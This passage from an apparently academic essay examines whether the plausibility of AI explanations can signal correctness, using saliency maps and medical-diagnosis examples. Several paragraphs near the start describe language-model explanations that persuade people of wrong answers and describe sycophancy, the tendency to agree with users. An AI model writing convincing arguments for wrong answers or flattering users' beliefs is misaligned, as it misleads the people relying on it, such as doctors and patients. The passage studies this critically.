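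The same concern applies to language models, which can explain their answers in words. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these explanations are often highly plausible but may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They cite Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's explanation often persuades people even when its answer is wrong. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this "adversarial helpfulness", because the explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

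Written explanations may be more misleading than saliency maps. A saliency map can only mark parts of the input, while a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more likely to match what the user already believes.

How convincing such an explanation is also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a patient even though a doctor notices the faulty reasoning. Lay people's plausibility ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will mislead doctors, and vice versa.

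One proposal is to have a language model set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This at least avoids presenting a single answer with a persuasive argument for it. But a model that can make one wrong diagnosis sound convincing can do the same for several, so the doctor would still need to check the evidence.

### Making plausibility track correctness

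Jin and colleagues propose that researchers keep using plausibility, but to predict whether an answer is right. Developers would compare the average plausibility of explanations for right and wrong answers, and prefer methods with a large difference. Ray and colleagues' helpfulness score is based on the same difference.

A moderate link between plausibility and correctness would improve team accuracy modestly. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, and plausibility follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. If the AI's accuracy is 0.8 and the human's is 0.7, a user who accepted every answer above the best possible plausibility threshold and answered the rest themselves would raise team accuracy to between 0.82 and 0.84. Few users would know where that threshold lies. A user strict enough to reject 60 percent of the right answers would lower team accuracy to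 about 0.78, below that of the AI alone.

A gain of 2 to 4 percentage points could matter in a hospital. But the AI's confidence may already show which answers are likely to be wrong, and it is much easier to display. Developers would need to check that plausibility adds information that confidence lacks. They could compare right and wrong answers given with the same confidence and test whether the right ones still have more plausible explanations.

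Judging explanations by this difference alone would also favour a system like the one Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights content words when a model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues avoid this by requiring explanations to pass a faithfulness test first, although the available tests often give conflicting results.

Requiring explanations to be faithful also limits how well their plausibility can indicate whether an answer is correct. In Boggust and colleagues' example, a classifier called a moped a motor scooter and its saliency map marked the moped. If the classifier used the moped, a faithful map must mark it, and users will find the map plausible even though the answer is wrong. Jin and colleagues describe a wrong conclusion with plausible reasons as logically invalid, but this standard comes from deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion.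 Evidence in a picture rarely guarantees a label. For example, a tumour can look low-grade to a careful surgeon and turn out to be high-grade.

For the same reason, training a model to use human-like evidence may not help people notice its mistakes. Jin and colleagues favour such training, as long as the explanations are plausible because of what the model has learned and not because of the explanation method. The training may well reduce errors caused by shortcuts, but these are the errors that a faithful heatmap could have exposed. If the model nearly always relies on the tumour, the heatmaps for its remaining mistakes will look as sensible as those for its right answers.
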